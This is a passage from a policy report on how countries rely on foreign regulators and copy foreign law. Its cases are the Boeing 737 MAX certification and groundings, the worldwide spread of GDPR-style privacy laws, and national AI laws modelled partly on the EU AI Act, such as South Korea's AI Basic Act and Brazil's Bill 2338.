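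When WHO decides whether to add a vaccine to its approved list, it relies heavily on the national regulator's reports if that regulator meets a strict standard, and does a full evaluation if not. *Alignment in post-approval changes (PAC) guidelines in emerging countries* describes this practice, and in it vaccine manufacturers argue that other countries should also accept the home regulator's verdict on later changes to a product. This would save the manufacturers money, but they have a point about minor changes, since a hundred separate reviews of one factory adjustment would probably find very little. Relying on another regulator's decision about a new use for a medicine is a bigger step. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*, published in 2026, describes an early trial of this for a cancer medicine and notes that experience with it is still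 limited.

### How other countries accept an aircraft

Aviation regulators rely on each other even more than medicine regulators do, because aircraft cross borders every day. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. Before an aircraft of a new type can get such a certificate, the authority in the manufacturer's country approves the design. Other authorities then "validate" this approval, usually by re-examining selected parts of the design.

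The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves Boeing's aircraft first, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates that approval under an agreement in force since May 2011. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, then EASA's head, told the European Parliament that this agreement had led EASA to involve itself less and less in projects the FAA had approved. Before 2018 this probably looked like a success, since each year of safe flying gave EASA more reason to trust the FAA.

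### The flaw that three sets of reviewers missed

The Boeing 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. US rules let Boeing meet a mixture of old and new requirements and did not require it to reassess parts that the redesign didn't affect. Boeing added software called MCAS to give the aircraft the handling that regulations required. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly.

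The FAA lacked the staff to examine all of Boeing's work itself, so it delegated authority to Boeing employees to check much of it first, as most aviation authorities do with manufacturers. In 2019 the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to find out what had gone wrong. The team's report, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly. The report also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who were supposed to be acting for the FAA, but it did not condemn delegation itself.

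MCAS, at first a fairly mild system, had also become much more aggressive during development, and Boeing had not updated all the safety documents to match. Information about it was removed from the draft pilots' manual. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand the system either.

EASA was the third line of defence for European passengers. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team concentrated on the new features that others had highlighted, such as the engines, displays and electronically controlled wing spoilers. Nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the team as new or critical. EASA later showed that it had the expertise to find the problem, but its choice of what to examine had depended on the judgement of the people it was checking. EASA validated the aircraft in March 2017, the same month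 the FAA certified it.

Part of the problem was a rule the regulators shared. The JATR team recommended that the FAA work with other authorities to revise their harmonised approach to certifying changed versions of old aircraft, because it did not adequately address how changes interact. Even a complete second review might therefore have missed a problem if EASA had applied the same rule in the same way.

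### Who stopped flying first?

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this kind of failure. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day. China's regulator also asked airlines to revise their flight manuals and give extra training, but no authority grounded the aircraft.

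In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to cope while Boeing worked on new software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, could not establish which senior FAA officials knew of the estimate. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft before the second crash.

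That crash happened on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX came down six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. The two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded its 97 aircraft on 11 March, noting that both accidents had involved new aircraft of the same type shortly after take-off. EASA, Britain, Australia and Singapore had followed by the end of 12 March, while the FAA still said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada and the United States stopped flights on 13 March. By then the FAA had better satellite data and a part from the wreck, which showed that the two flights had behaved alike.

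Fortune (2019) described Britain and Australia as breaking with convention, since the FAA had decided for decades which aircraft were fit to fly. China had also usually followed the FAA. Goh, reporting for Reuters, linked China's new confidence to the growth of its aviation industry, and also cited industry sources who said China had struggled to win FAA approval for a Chinese-built airliner. The Chinese regulator denied that the trade war with Washington had influenced its decision to ground the aircraft. Its motives may well have been mixed, but a wrong grounding would have meant a few days of cancelled flights, so it didn't need to be sure the aircraft was unsafe.

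The countries that acted first that week probably saved no lives by doing so, because no other 737 MAX crashed between 11 and 13 March. The 132 days between the two accidents mattered far more. During that time, every country could legally stop flights in its own airspace, but the most useful information was in the United States. The JATR team noted that limits on sharing information after an accident left other authorities "reliant on the State of Design to act in their interest".

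### Separate reviews, similar repairs

After the groundings, some authorities stopped relying on the FAA's judgement for this aircraft. About 20 EASA experts worked on it for 20 months, according to EASA (2020), and Transport Canada (2021) reported more than 15,000 hours of review. EASA ran its own flight tests and found that damage to one bundle of wires could also make the tail push the nose down. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

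EASA also raised the minimum height for using the autopilot. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in half a second, and EASA thought a full second was safer.

The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020. EASA issued its own order in January 2021 and said in it that it had not adopted the FAA's. The two orders required the same physical and software changes but differed on how to fly the aircraft. EASA explicitly let pilots switch off the "stick shaker", a loud vibrating alarm, if a faulty sensor had set it off, and it temporarily banned the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Canada set its own training requirements and also let pilots silence the alarm. Transport Canada (2020) reports that other authorities later took up concerns it had raised with the FAA. Chen and Broderick, in *China Green-Lights Boeing 737 MAX Modifications*, report that China's December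 2021 order required essentially the same measures as the US one.

The extra reviews did more than duplicate the FAA's work, although they reached very similar conclusions. The reviewers talked to each other and to Boeing throughout, so the FAA's conclusions include some of what the other reviewers found. Reviewing independently also caused little fragmentation. Boeing didn't have to build a different aircraft for Europe, and the remaining differences were handled in a manual and a training course.

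Smaller authorities could then choose whose work to use. Britain, which had just left the EU's system, based its order on EASA's technical findings. The Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Use and Resumption of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft Operations* (2022) accepted aircraft that met the FAA's order or had equivalent changes. Neither authority needed 20 experts of its own, because a few independent reviewers had already provided a second opinion.

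### The safety record as a whole

Two crashes are a poor basis for judging the whole system. Flying has become far safer since the first jet airliners, over decades in which countries used common minimum standards and accepted each other's certificates. By 2019 the five-year average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to JATR. At that rate, the full 737 MAX fleet of 387 aircraft, each flying four times a day, would have had a fatal crash about once every five years. The actual fleet, which was smaller for most of the period, had two in less than five months.

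Common standards can't explain all of the long improvement in safety, because engines, navigation, weather forecasting and pilot training got better too. Still, the record makes it hard to argue that reliance is generally dangerous. That record is also partly the result of countries sharing evidence as well as decisions. International rules set out how to investigate a crash and who may take part, so Australian, Singaporean and American specialists helped Indonesia read the Lion Air flight recorder, and a French laboratory read the one from the crash in Ethiopia.

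### What makes reliance safer?

An authority that relies on foreign decisions needs enough expertise to recognise a bad one, though not enough to repeat every review. Skills fade if nobody uses them, so an agency that accepts every foreign decision for ten years may lose the ability to question them. Doing a few full reviews a year, as in the example of the ten medicines agencies, would help prevent this.

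Expertise is of little use without the underlying evidence. Kelsey could ask for more data and wait for it. EASA had capable engineers in 2017, but they didn't know that MCAS needed their attention. A follower could protect itself by examining randomly chosen parts of a product, so that neither the manufacturer nor the lead authority controls what it sees.

A country can sensibly rely on others to approve a product, but it also has to be willing to be the first to suspend one. Approval takes months of specialist work, whereas a suspension is usually temporary, and the evidence for it may come from the country's own hospitals or airports before the lead authority has seen it. WHO's advice to concentrate on watching for side effects suits this approach well, as long as a small regulator that sees a warning sign doesn't wait for a larger one to confirm it.

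### Why AI has little to rely on yet

Much of this reliance assumes that a regulator has made a decision about a particular product, which is still uncommon in AI. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, but the assessment is largely about political content, so it is of little use to a government worried about other dangers. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to produce documentation, but no EU authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets the company assess its own system. AI safety institutes test some models but don't license them. A middle power that accepts a model because it complies with EU law may therefore be relying mostly on the developer, much as EASA relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing.

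Medical devices are an exception. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on how regulators can rely on each other's work (IMDRF, 2026). A small country could rely on an FDA decision about software that reads chest X-rays, though it should still check that the software works on its own patients and scanners.

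Even if a large regulator began approving general-purpose AI models, middle powers would find it harder to rely on those approvals than on approvals of medicines or aircraft. Every thalidomide tablet contained the same drug, and an airline can't quickly redesign its aircraft, but a developer can change a model every few weeks, and another company can retrain it or connect it to new tools. A middle power would have to find out whether its citizens were using the version that the foreign regulator had tested.

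## What happened after other countries copied European privacy law?

European privacy law spread widely, but the countries that copied it enforce it very unevenly. Governments have mostly copied the law's text and then had to enforce it themselves, whereas medicine and aircraft regulators rely on each other's decisions about particular products. People who expect the AI Act to spread often cite privacy law as a precedent, because the same EU institutions wrote both laws and many of the same companies have to obey them.

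### How far it spread

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and the average since 2020 is 5.4. The total depends on what one counts as a country and as a privacy law. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey reached a lower figure at about the same time in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*.

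The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and by February 2019 Privacy Laws & Business (2019) already listed 132 national privacy laws. Many of them resembled the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 EU directive, so they are not all copies of the GDPR. To measure European influence, Greenleaf picked ten features that the directive had and the OECD's older privacy guidelines lacked, such as an independent regulator and limits on sending data abroad. In 2012 the average law outside Europe had about seven of the ten.

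Countries have since moved closer to the EU largely by amending their existing laws. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concludes for the first time that revisions now matter more than new laws, so counting new laws misses much of the convergence.

Greenleaf classifies this as a *de jure* Brussels effect. It is therefore good evidence that parliaments will copy an EU law, but weaker evidence that companies will voluntarily apply one worldwide.

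### The reward for having a similar law

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU. If a European company wants a call centre in Nairobi to handle its customers' records, it usually has to sign contract clauses that the European Commission has approved in advance. A multinational can instead ask a regulator to approve its internal privacy rules, though approval can take years.

An adequacy decision makes both unnecessary. In it, the European Commission finds that a country's protection of personal data is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, which lets data flow there as freely as between member states. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the EU's privacy regulators give an opinion, and representatives of the member states approve it. The Commission reviews the decision periodically and can withdraw it.

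This gives other governments a reason to match EU law whatever they think of its merits. In January 2024 the Commission renewed 11 older adequacy decisions. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, was delighted that the countries had brought their rules "into line with ours", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission announces extension of its adequacy decisions for transfer of data*. The reward also seems worthwhile. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a January 2026 paper from a think tank that technology companies help to fund, cites a study in which adequacy increased countries' digital trade by up to 14%.

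Most countries with privacy laws have never received an adequacy decision, though. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission finds that EU personal data flows can continue* lists 15 countries and territories that had one in January 2024, and Brazil became the sixteenth two years later. Those 16 are about a tenth of the non-EU countries with privacy laws. Some of the others may have hoped for a decision without getting one, but CEPA thinks many also copied the GDPR because they shared Europe's concerns.

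The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so copying it doesn't give a country's companies easier access to the European market. Governments therefore have less reason to copy it than they had to copy the GDPR. Companies may also find it easier to keep AI compliance separate for each market.

### What Brazil, Japan and South Korea copied

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 has most of the GDPR's main parts. Companies need a legal basis for using personal data, people can see, correct and delete what a company holds on them, and foreign companies have to comply if they handle the data of people in Brazil. But Brazil allows ten legal bases instead of the GDPR's six, including one for protecting credit. It also caps fines at 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil and 50 million reais per violation, whereas EU regulators can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

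Despite these differences, Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data protection systems in January 2026. According to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*, companies no longer need extra contract clauses to send data between the two. The EU had signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur less than two weeks earlier, and eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* describes the decisions as complementing that agreement. The decisions may therefore reflect trade policy as well as the quality of Brazil's law.

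Japan kept its own law and wrote stricter supplementary rules that applied only to data from the EU. When the EU recognised Japan's protections as "essentially equivalent" to its own in 2019, Japan's regulator couldn't fine companies itself. A company that disobeyed one of its orders risked a criminal fine of at most 300,000 yen, or less than $3,000. The EU evidently did not think equivalence required equally large penalties.

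South Korea also wrote supplementary rules for European data before the EU recognised its data protection as adequate in 2021. For a while, a Korean company had to treat a French customer's data more carefully in some ways than a Korean customer's. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2026) reports that South Korea has since put two of these rules and part of a third into its general law, so they protect everyone. South Korea has also given people a right to refuse some automated decisions or ask for an explanation, as the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* notes.

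South Korea followed the EU on data transfers, but some of its newer rules take their own approach to how companies govern themselves. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* describes amendments that require some large data handlers to get board approval before appointing or dismissing a chief privacy officer, and that make a national security certificate mandatory for some organisations.

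### India borrowed the wording more than the structure

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". The GDPR's definition is nearly the same but omits "unconditional", and both laws require a clear affirmative action. ITIF treats the Act as another example of countries mirroring the GDPR.

But the two laws work differently. The GDPR allows data to leave the EU only if a company has an approved way of protecting it, whereas India allows transfers to any country its government hasn't restricted. The EU requires regulators to be independent of governments, while India's government appoints the members of its Data Protection Board and can exempt state agencies from much of the Act. India's law also has no special category for sensitive data such as health records, and its largest fine is a fixed 2.5 billion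 rupees (about $30 million) instead of a share of revenue.

India's privacy law is close to the EU's on consent rules and data rights but differs much more on data transfers and the regulator's independence, so how similar a survey found them would depend on which provisions it covered. It is too early to compare the laws' effects, because India published the rules needed to bring its law into force only in November 2025.

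### Which alternatives lost out?

The main rival to the European model was a more market-centred one. The World Bank's *Mapping Data Governance Legal Frameworks Around the World* associates this model with the United States and APEC, a group of Pacific economies, and says this model relies on voluntary private standards. Under APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules, for example, an approved body certifies a company's privacy practices so that other companies can trust it with data.

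Adequacy has discouraged this alternative in at least one country. South Korea takes part in the APEC scheme, but in its 2026 review the European Commission invited the Korean regulator to clarify that the certificates are not a valid way of transferring data under Korean law. The EU's concern is understandable, since a country with looser transfer rules could pass European data on to places with weak protection. The same weakest-link problem can justify common rules for dangerous AI models. But the EU's position makes it harder for South Korea to test whether certification would work as well.

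ITIF also cites Kenya, whose 2019 law borrowed heavily from the GDPR even though the African Union already had its own convention on data protection. But that convention was a weak alternative, because it came into force only in 2023 and its privacy provisions had also borrowed a good deal from Europe.

Convergence left room for some variety. *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (2021), by the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of privacy regulators, compared ten privacy frameworks and found broad agreement that data should stay protected when it crosses borders, but different ways of protecting it. Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions in 2025, and the EU still renewed its adequacy decision that December. A government can apparently experiment a little without losing access to European data, but one that wants to change its law substantially has to worry about the Commission's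 reaction.

Schwartz (2019), a legal scholar, argues that the EU also drew on privacy innovations from elsewhere. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and the GDPR later included a similar duty. "Privacy by design", or building privacy into a product from the start, came largely from a regulator in Ontario. If California and Ontario had copied the EU's 1995 directive, the GDPR might well have been worse. This is probably the best argument that the history of privacy law offers for letting middle powers experiment with AI rules.

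### Did people get more privacy?

Even in the EU, the GDPR's effects on privacy were mixed. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies they used for jobs such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites cut their use of these companies by 15% for EU visitors. But they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both effects had mostly faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

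Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used records from a company that served online travel sites. Once sites had to ask permission to track visitors, the company saw 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the rest for longer. A likely reason is that people who used to delete their cookies, and so kept reappearing as new visitors, now refused tracking. Refusing protects them better than deleting cookies did, but the permission requirement did little for people who clicked "accept".

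The harm to business is clearer. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps. The number of new apps fell by half in the following months. Some of the apps that disappeared may have been abandoned or intrusive, but the fall in new ones is harder to dismiss.

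ITIF also cites a study in which EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15% relative to American firms. ITIF counts this as a harm, but the GDPR was partly meant to reduce data collection. The same reduction can hurt a software company and benefit its customers, and the study can't show which effect is larger.

Other countries could expect similar effects only if they enforced their laws, and enforcement varies enormously. In the GDPR's first eight months, people made 95,000 complaints under it and companies reported 41,500 data breaches, according to Privacy Laws & Business. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion. That same year, Brazil's regulator imposed its first fine, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), on a small telemarketing company.

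South Korea is much closer to the EU. In 2022 its regulator fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won ($72 million) for using people's data without proper consent. It still imposes smaller fines, such as one of 252 million won on an Apple affiliate in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Commission fined Apple KRW 252 million*).

People's data can be unsafe even where regulators impose large fines. A wave of data breaches in South Korea in 2025 exposed failures of basic security controls at some of the country's largest platforms. MLex's *Wave of data breaches forces South Korea to rethink privacy enforcement* adds that certification offered little reassurance once those controls had failed. The Commission's favourable review of South Korea mostly examined whether the country had the right rules and used them, which is easier to check than whether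 companies lose less data.

Poorer countries often have the law without the means to enforce it. ITIF reports that Kenya's regulator had barely a quarter of the resources it needed under its plan for 2022 to 2025. In 2022 Cape Verde's regulator issued more than 1,300 authorisations for sending data abroad and no fines. It spent its scarce staff time on the paperwork of a European-style law. It is hard to see how most people in Cape Verde benefited.

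### Is exporting EU rules harmful to poorer countries?

ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses access to its market to make poorer countries adopt rules they had no part in writing, and that these rules raise costs and favour large Western companies. For example, ITIF reports that by 2021, 17 Western firms and four domestic ones were selling privacy technology in Brazil. It recommends that poorer countries write more flexible rules of their own and cooperate regionally.

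The enforcement problem is real, and critics without ITIF's industry ties have raised it too, including those cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Some of ITIF's evidence for economic harm is much weaker. It reports that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR took effect only in 2018, and Indonesia did not pass its own general privacy law until 2022. ITIF also blames the GDPR for requirements to store data locally. The GDPR restricts transfers, which can push companies towards local storage, but it does not require local storage, so a country that bans data from leaving has gone further than the EU did.

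Schwartz gives a different account of how the EU uses its power. In his case studies, the EU had significant leverage, but it negotiated with other governments, accepted several routes to adequacy and applied the adequacy requirement flexibly. Brazil, Japan and South Korea fit this account fairly well. But they are also large economies that the EU wanted to trade with, so they could expect more patience than a small country.

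Kenya is a better test. ITIF complained that the EU had supported Kenya's privacy bill and held it up as a model, but had not given Kenya an adequacy decision. In November 2026 the two sides finished two years of technical talks, and Kenya could become the first African country with an adequacy deal, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Both sides still have to adopt the deal formally. Kenya hopes it will attract more outsourcing work. That would be a concrete benefit of copying the GDPR, but it would come at least seven years after Kenya passed its law.

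Kenya chose its law, but that doesn't mean the choice was a good one. A government can freely accept a rule that suits its exporters and does little for anyone else. India, which has a much larger market, wrote a looser law and did without an EU adequacy decision. Kenya could have done the same, but its outsourcing companies would have had more to lose.

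## Which countries have copied the EU AI Act, and what did they change?

By late November 2026, no large economy outside the EU had enacted anything close to the whole AI Act. Several countries had adopted its basic idea of sorting AI uses by risk and putting most of the duties on the riskiest, but they left out its bans, its large fines or both. The EU had rewarded governments for copying its privacy law by easing data transfers, but it promised no such reward for copying the AI Act, so domestic politics explains much of what these countries kept and dropped.

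### The parts a country could copy

The AI Act has several parts that another legislature could copy separately. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and treating them accordingly) and emotion recognition at work. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control. It requires companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. It also sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

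The duties for high-risk systems require the most work. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make the software accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer that buys the software has separate duties about how it uses it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) lists maximum fines from €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover to €35 million or 7%, depending on the violation.

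### The national record

| Country | Law or bill | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The AI Act itself | Norway is incorporating it into national law |
| Peru | Law of 2023, with detailed regulations from 2025 | Regulations in force since January 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
| Kazakhstan | AI law of November 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
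| Vietnam | AI law of December 2025 | In force since March 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Passed the Senate in December 2024; in the lower house in November 2026 |
| Chile | Bill on AI systems | Passed the lower house; in the Senate in spring 2026 |
| Colombia | Bill 025 of 2026 | In the lower house in August 2026 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 |
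| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | In force, without penalties |
| Taiwan | Basic act of December 2025 | In force; mostly principles and instructions to ministries |

Norway follows the Act most closely, but it had little choice because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the EU's single market in return for adopting most of the market's rules. Switzerland also trades heavily with the EU, but it is outside the EEA and decided against copying the Act. According to CEPA, Swiss officials want their rules to be compatible with the EU's so that Swiss firms don't suffer, but they prefer targeted changes to existing laws. The Swiss government planned to draft a bill by the end of 2026 to carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention, a separate treaty. These two cases suggest that countries that trade heavily with the EU copy the Act in full when a treaty requires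 it, and otherwise follow it much more loosely.

Peru passed its AI law in July 2023, almost a year before the EU finished the AI Act, so it could only have borrowed from a draft. Its 2025 regulations are closer to the EU model, with some banned uses and a high-risk category. CEPA reports that Peru's lawmakers had introduced seventeen more AI bills, but that analysts doubted the country had the oversight to make its rules work.

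Vietnam and Kazakhstan borrowed parts of the EU AI Act. Both sort AI systems by risk, and Kazakhstan also bans practices such as social scoring. Vietnam's law replaced AI provisions in an earlier law on the digital technology industry that had been in force for only two months.

Other middle powers decided against a general law of this kind. India concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at present, because regulators can apply existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and data. The UK set out a similar approach in 2023, leaving AI to each sector's regulators. Australia's government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped the plan in 2025.

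Singapore has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its 2023 national strategy calls for rules that are "risk-based, tiered" and adapted to each sector. It contrasts AI in video games with AI that helps managers choose whom to hire. Risk tiers alone therefore don't show that a country copied the EU.

### Three laws compared with the EU's

South Korea's law is the most important partial copy of the EU AI Act because it is in force in a rich country with a large technology industry. Brazil's bill is closer to the Act, while Japan's law takes almost nothing from it.

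| | EU | South Korea | Brazil (Senate's version) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Eight practices | None | Several, including autonomous weapons | None |
| High-risk uses | Eight areas, plus safety parts of some regulated products | Ten areas, called "high-impact" | A high-risk tier | No tiers |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties, heavier for the most capable | Safety duties above a compute threshold | Separate duties | No separate duties |
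| Who has duties | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors, each with their own | "AI business operators" | Developers, distributors and deployers | Companies must cooperate with the government |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 50 million reais per violation, capped at 2% of revenue in Brazil | None |

Japan's government can publicly name companies that behave badly, but it cannot fine them under this law. The law mainly sets up a body led by the prime minister to plan AI policy, and promises guidelines consistent with international standards. Japan could still converge with other countries through those guidelines, even though it rejected the EU's legal structure.

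### What South Korea kept

South Korea's list of high-impact uses includes many of the same uses as the EU's, such as hiring, loans, student assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), shows that the list also includes drinking water, nuclear facilities and medical devices. Companies that provide high-impact AI have duties that closely resemble those in the EU. They must manage risks, keep documents, arrange human supervision and plan how to explain the AI's results.

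The term "high-impact" in Korea's law came from Canada, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Korean lawmakers had previously called this category "high-risk", as the EU does. Canada's bill influenced Korea's law even though the bill never passed. A country that appears to follow Brussels can therefore also be learning from, or imitating, another middle power.

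South Korea dropped all of the EU Act's bans. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies can keep offering the systems South Korea's law covers as long as they meet the relevant duties. APC, a network of civil-society groups, objects to the lack of bans and to an exemption for AI used in defence or national security.

South Korea also made a subtler change to whom the law protects. The EU Act distinguishes the company that makes an AI system from the one that uses it, and is meant to protect the people the system affects. South Korea's Act has one broad category of "AI business operator", and most of its protections are for "users". The science and technology ministry, which administers the Act, then interpreted "users" to include businesses that use AI in their own work.

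If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, for example, the developer's main duties are to protect the employer. Park finds that only the impact assessment provision protects people such as the applicants, and the Act encourages these assessments but doesn't require them. This interpretation could greatly affect who benefits from the law, but a survey that only checked whether both laws regulate hiring software would miss it.

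Park attributes the change partly to the ministry's history of regulating telephone and internet companies, where it makes sense to protect customers from a powerful supplier. That protection is less justified when the customer is a large bank that can negotiate its own contract with a small AI developer. A presidential council has since told the ministry to amend the Act and its regulations to correct problems like this.

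South Korea's fines are much lower than the EU's. For a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the largest EU fine would be €700 million, and the largest South Korean fine would be about $20,000. The ministry can also order a company to correct a violation or suspend a service, which could cost the company far more than the fine. But Digital Today reports that the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. A company could easily decide that ignoring a duty is cheaper than meeting it, at least until the ministry shows it is willing to use its stronger powers.

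### Who shaped the South Korean law?

The ministry wanted a law quickly and, in Park's account, also wanted authority over a technology that other ministries were competing to regulate. A general AI law gave it that authority, whereas separate rules for medicine, finance and transport would have left more power with other agencies. In 2021 Park advised the ministry against copying the EU, and later helped draft proposals to change the Act. Park is therefore a well-informed opponent, and officials might describe the ministry's motives differently.

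Civil-society groups pushed for a stricter law, including EU-style bans. They also opposed the ministry's preferred principle of "allow first, regulate later", which the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting in 2023. An earlier version of the bill failed when the legislature's term ended in 2024. Legislators removed the principle before passing the new version, but they did not adopt the bans the groups wanted.

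Companies wanted less regulation. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the South Korean government not to require outside certification. Local technology companies such as Naver and Kakao liked the Act's support for industry but worried about the duties it imposed. Park thinks these companies' strength at home helped South Korea depart from the EU model, because the government had to consider large domestic platforms as well as foreign ones.

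Legislators did not examine the result very carefully. Eleven of the responsible committee's twenty members were former journalists, and only three had a background in science or technology. The committee combined nineteen bills into one, and the chair of another committee argued for passing the law first and fixing any gaps later. The process took more than four years, but political disagreement caused much of the delay.

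Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that companies still found the definition of "high-impact" unclear after the Act took effect. In a December 2025 survey, 98% of 101 AI startups said they weren't ready to comply. Startups have an interest in asking for more time, but the government evidently took the problem seriously enough to suspend fines.

### Brazil replaced one bill with another

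Brazil was already considering a different law before it turned to the EU's model. In 2021 the lower house passed a 2020 bill that set out principles and guidelines for AI. The Senate then asked a commission of jurists to prepare a new text, which became Bill 2338 in 2023. Rede GN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* lists four AI bills before the Senate that August, including both of these. The Senate considered them together and passed Bill 2338.

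The Brazilian Senate's version has four risk levels. It bans AI that predicts crimes and, according to Vilela, systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. The EU also restricts some crime prediction, but it does not include autonomous weapons in its list of banned practices. Almada says the bill reinforces the fundamental-rights side of the EU approach, so Brazil was trying to go further than the EU on this point.

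Brazil also added a rule that would make AI developers pay the owners of creative works (Caldero 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). The EU Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it does not itself require payment. If Brazil enacted its rule, other countries could see whether developers paid, withheld their models or found ways around it, which they couldn't learn from an exact copy of the EU Act.

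Brazil's AI bill uses the limits on fines from the country's own data protection law rather than those in the EU AI Act. Brazilian regulators and companies already know that law's system of fines, so reusing it probably makes the AI bill easier to apply.

Brazil has also debated the bill at length. Senators proposed almost 200 amendments before the vote on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A committee of the lower house then held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). These debates gave Brazilians a chance to decide which of the EU's rules suited their country. Brazil is therefore a better example of informed borrowing than of followership, even though its bill is closer to the EU Act than South Korea's law is.

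Industry has pushed for a weaker text. Its objections had already softened some of the high-risk provisions, according to CEPA. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reports that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the lower house's version, favours more flexible duties and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. The visits show that foreign developers had access to the person drafting the text, but they don't prove that these companies changed his mind.

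Brazil's lower house postponed its vote on the bill until after the October 2026 elections, and the bill was still before the house in late November. A separate government bill would create the system of regulators needed to enforce it (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, 2026). If Brazil passed the first bill without the second, it would have detailed duties but no clear way to check compliance.

### Colombia and the problem of capacity

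Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 has drawn the strongest criticism for copying the EU AI Act without the means to enforce it. The bill would apply to developers, providers and deployers of AI, and would require risk assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for systems that could significantly affect people's rights. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, accepts that the country needs AI rules but calls this approach "regulatory mimicry".

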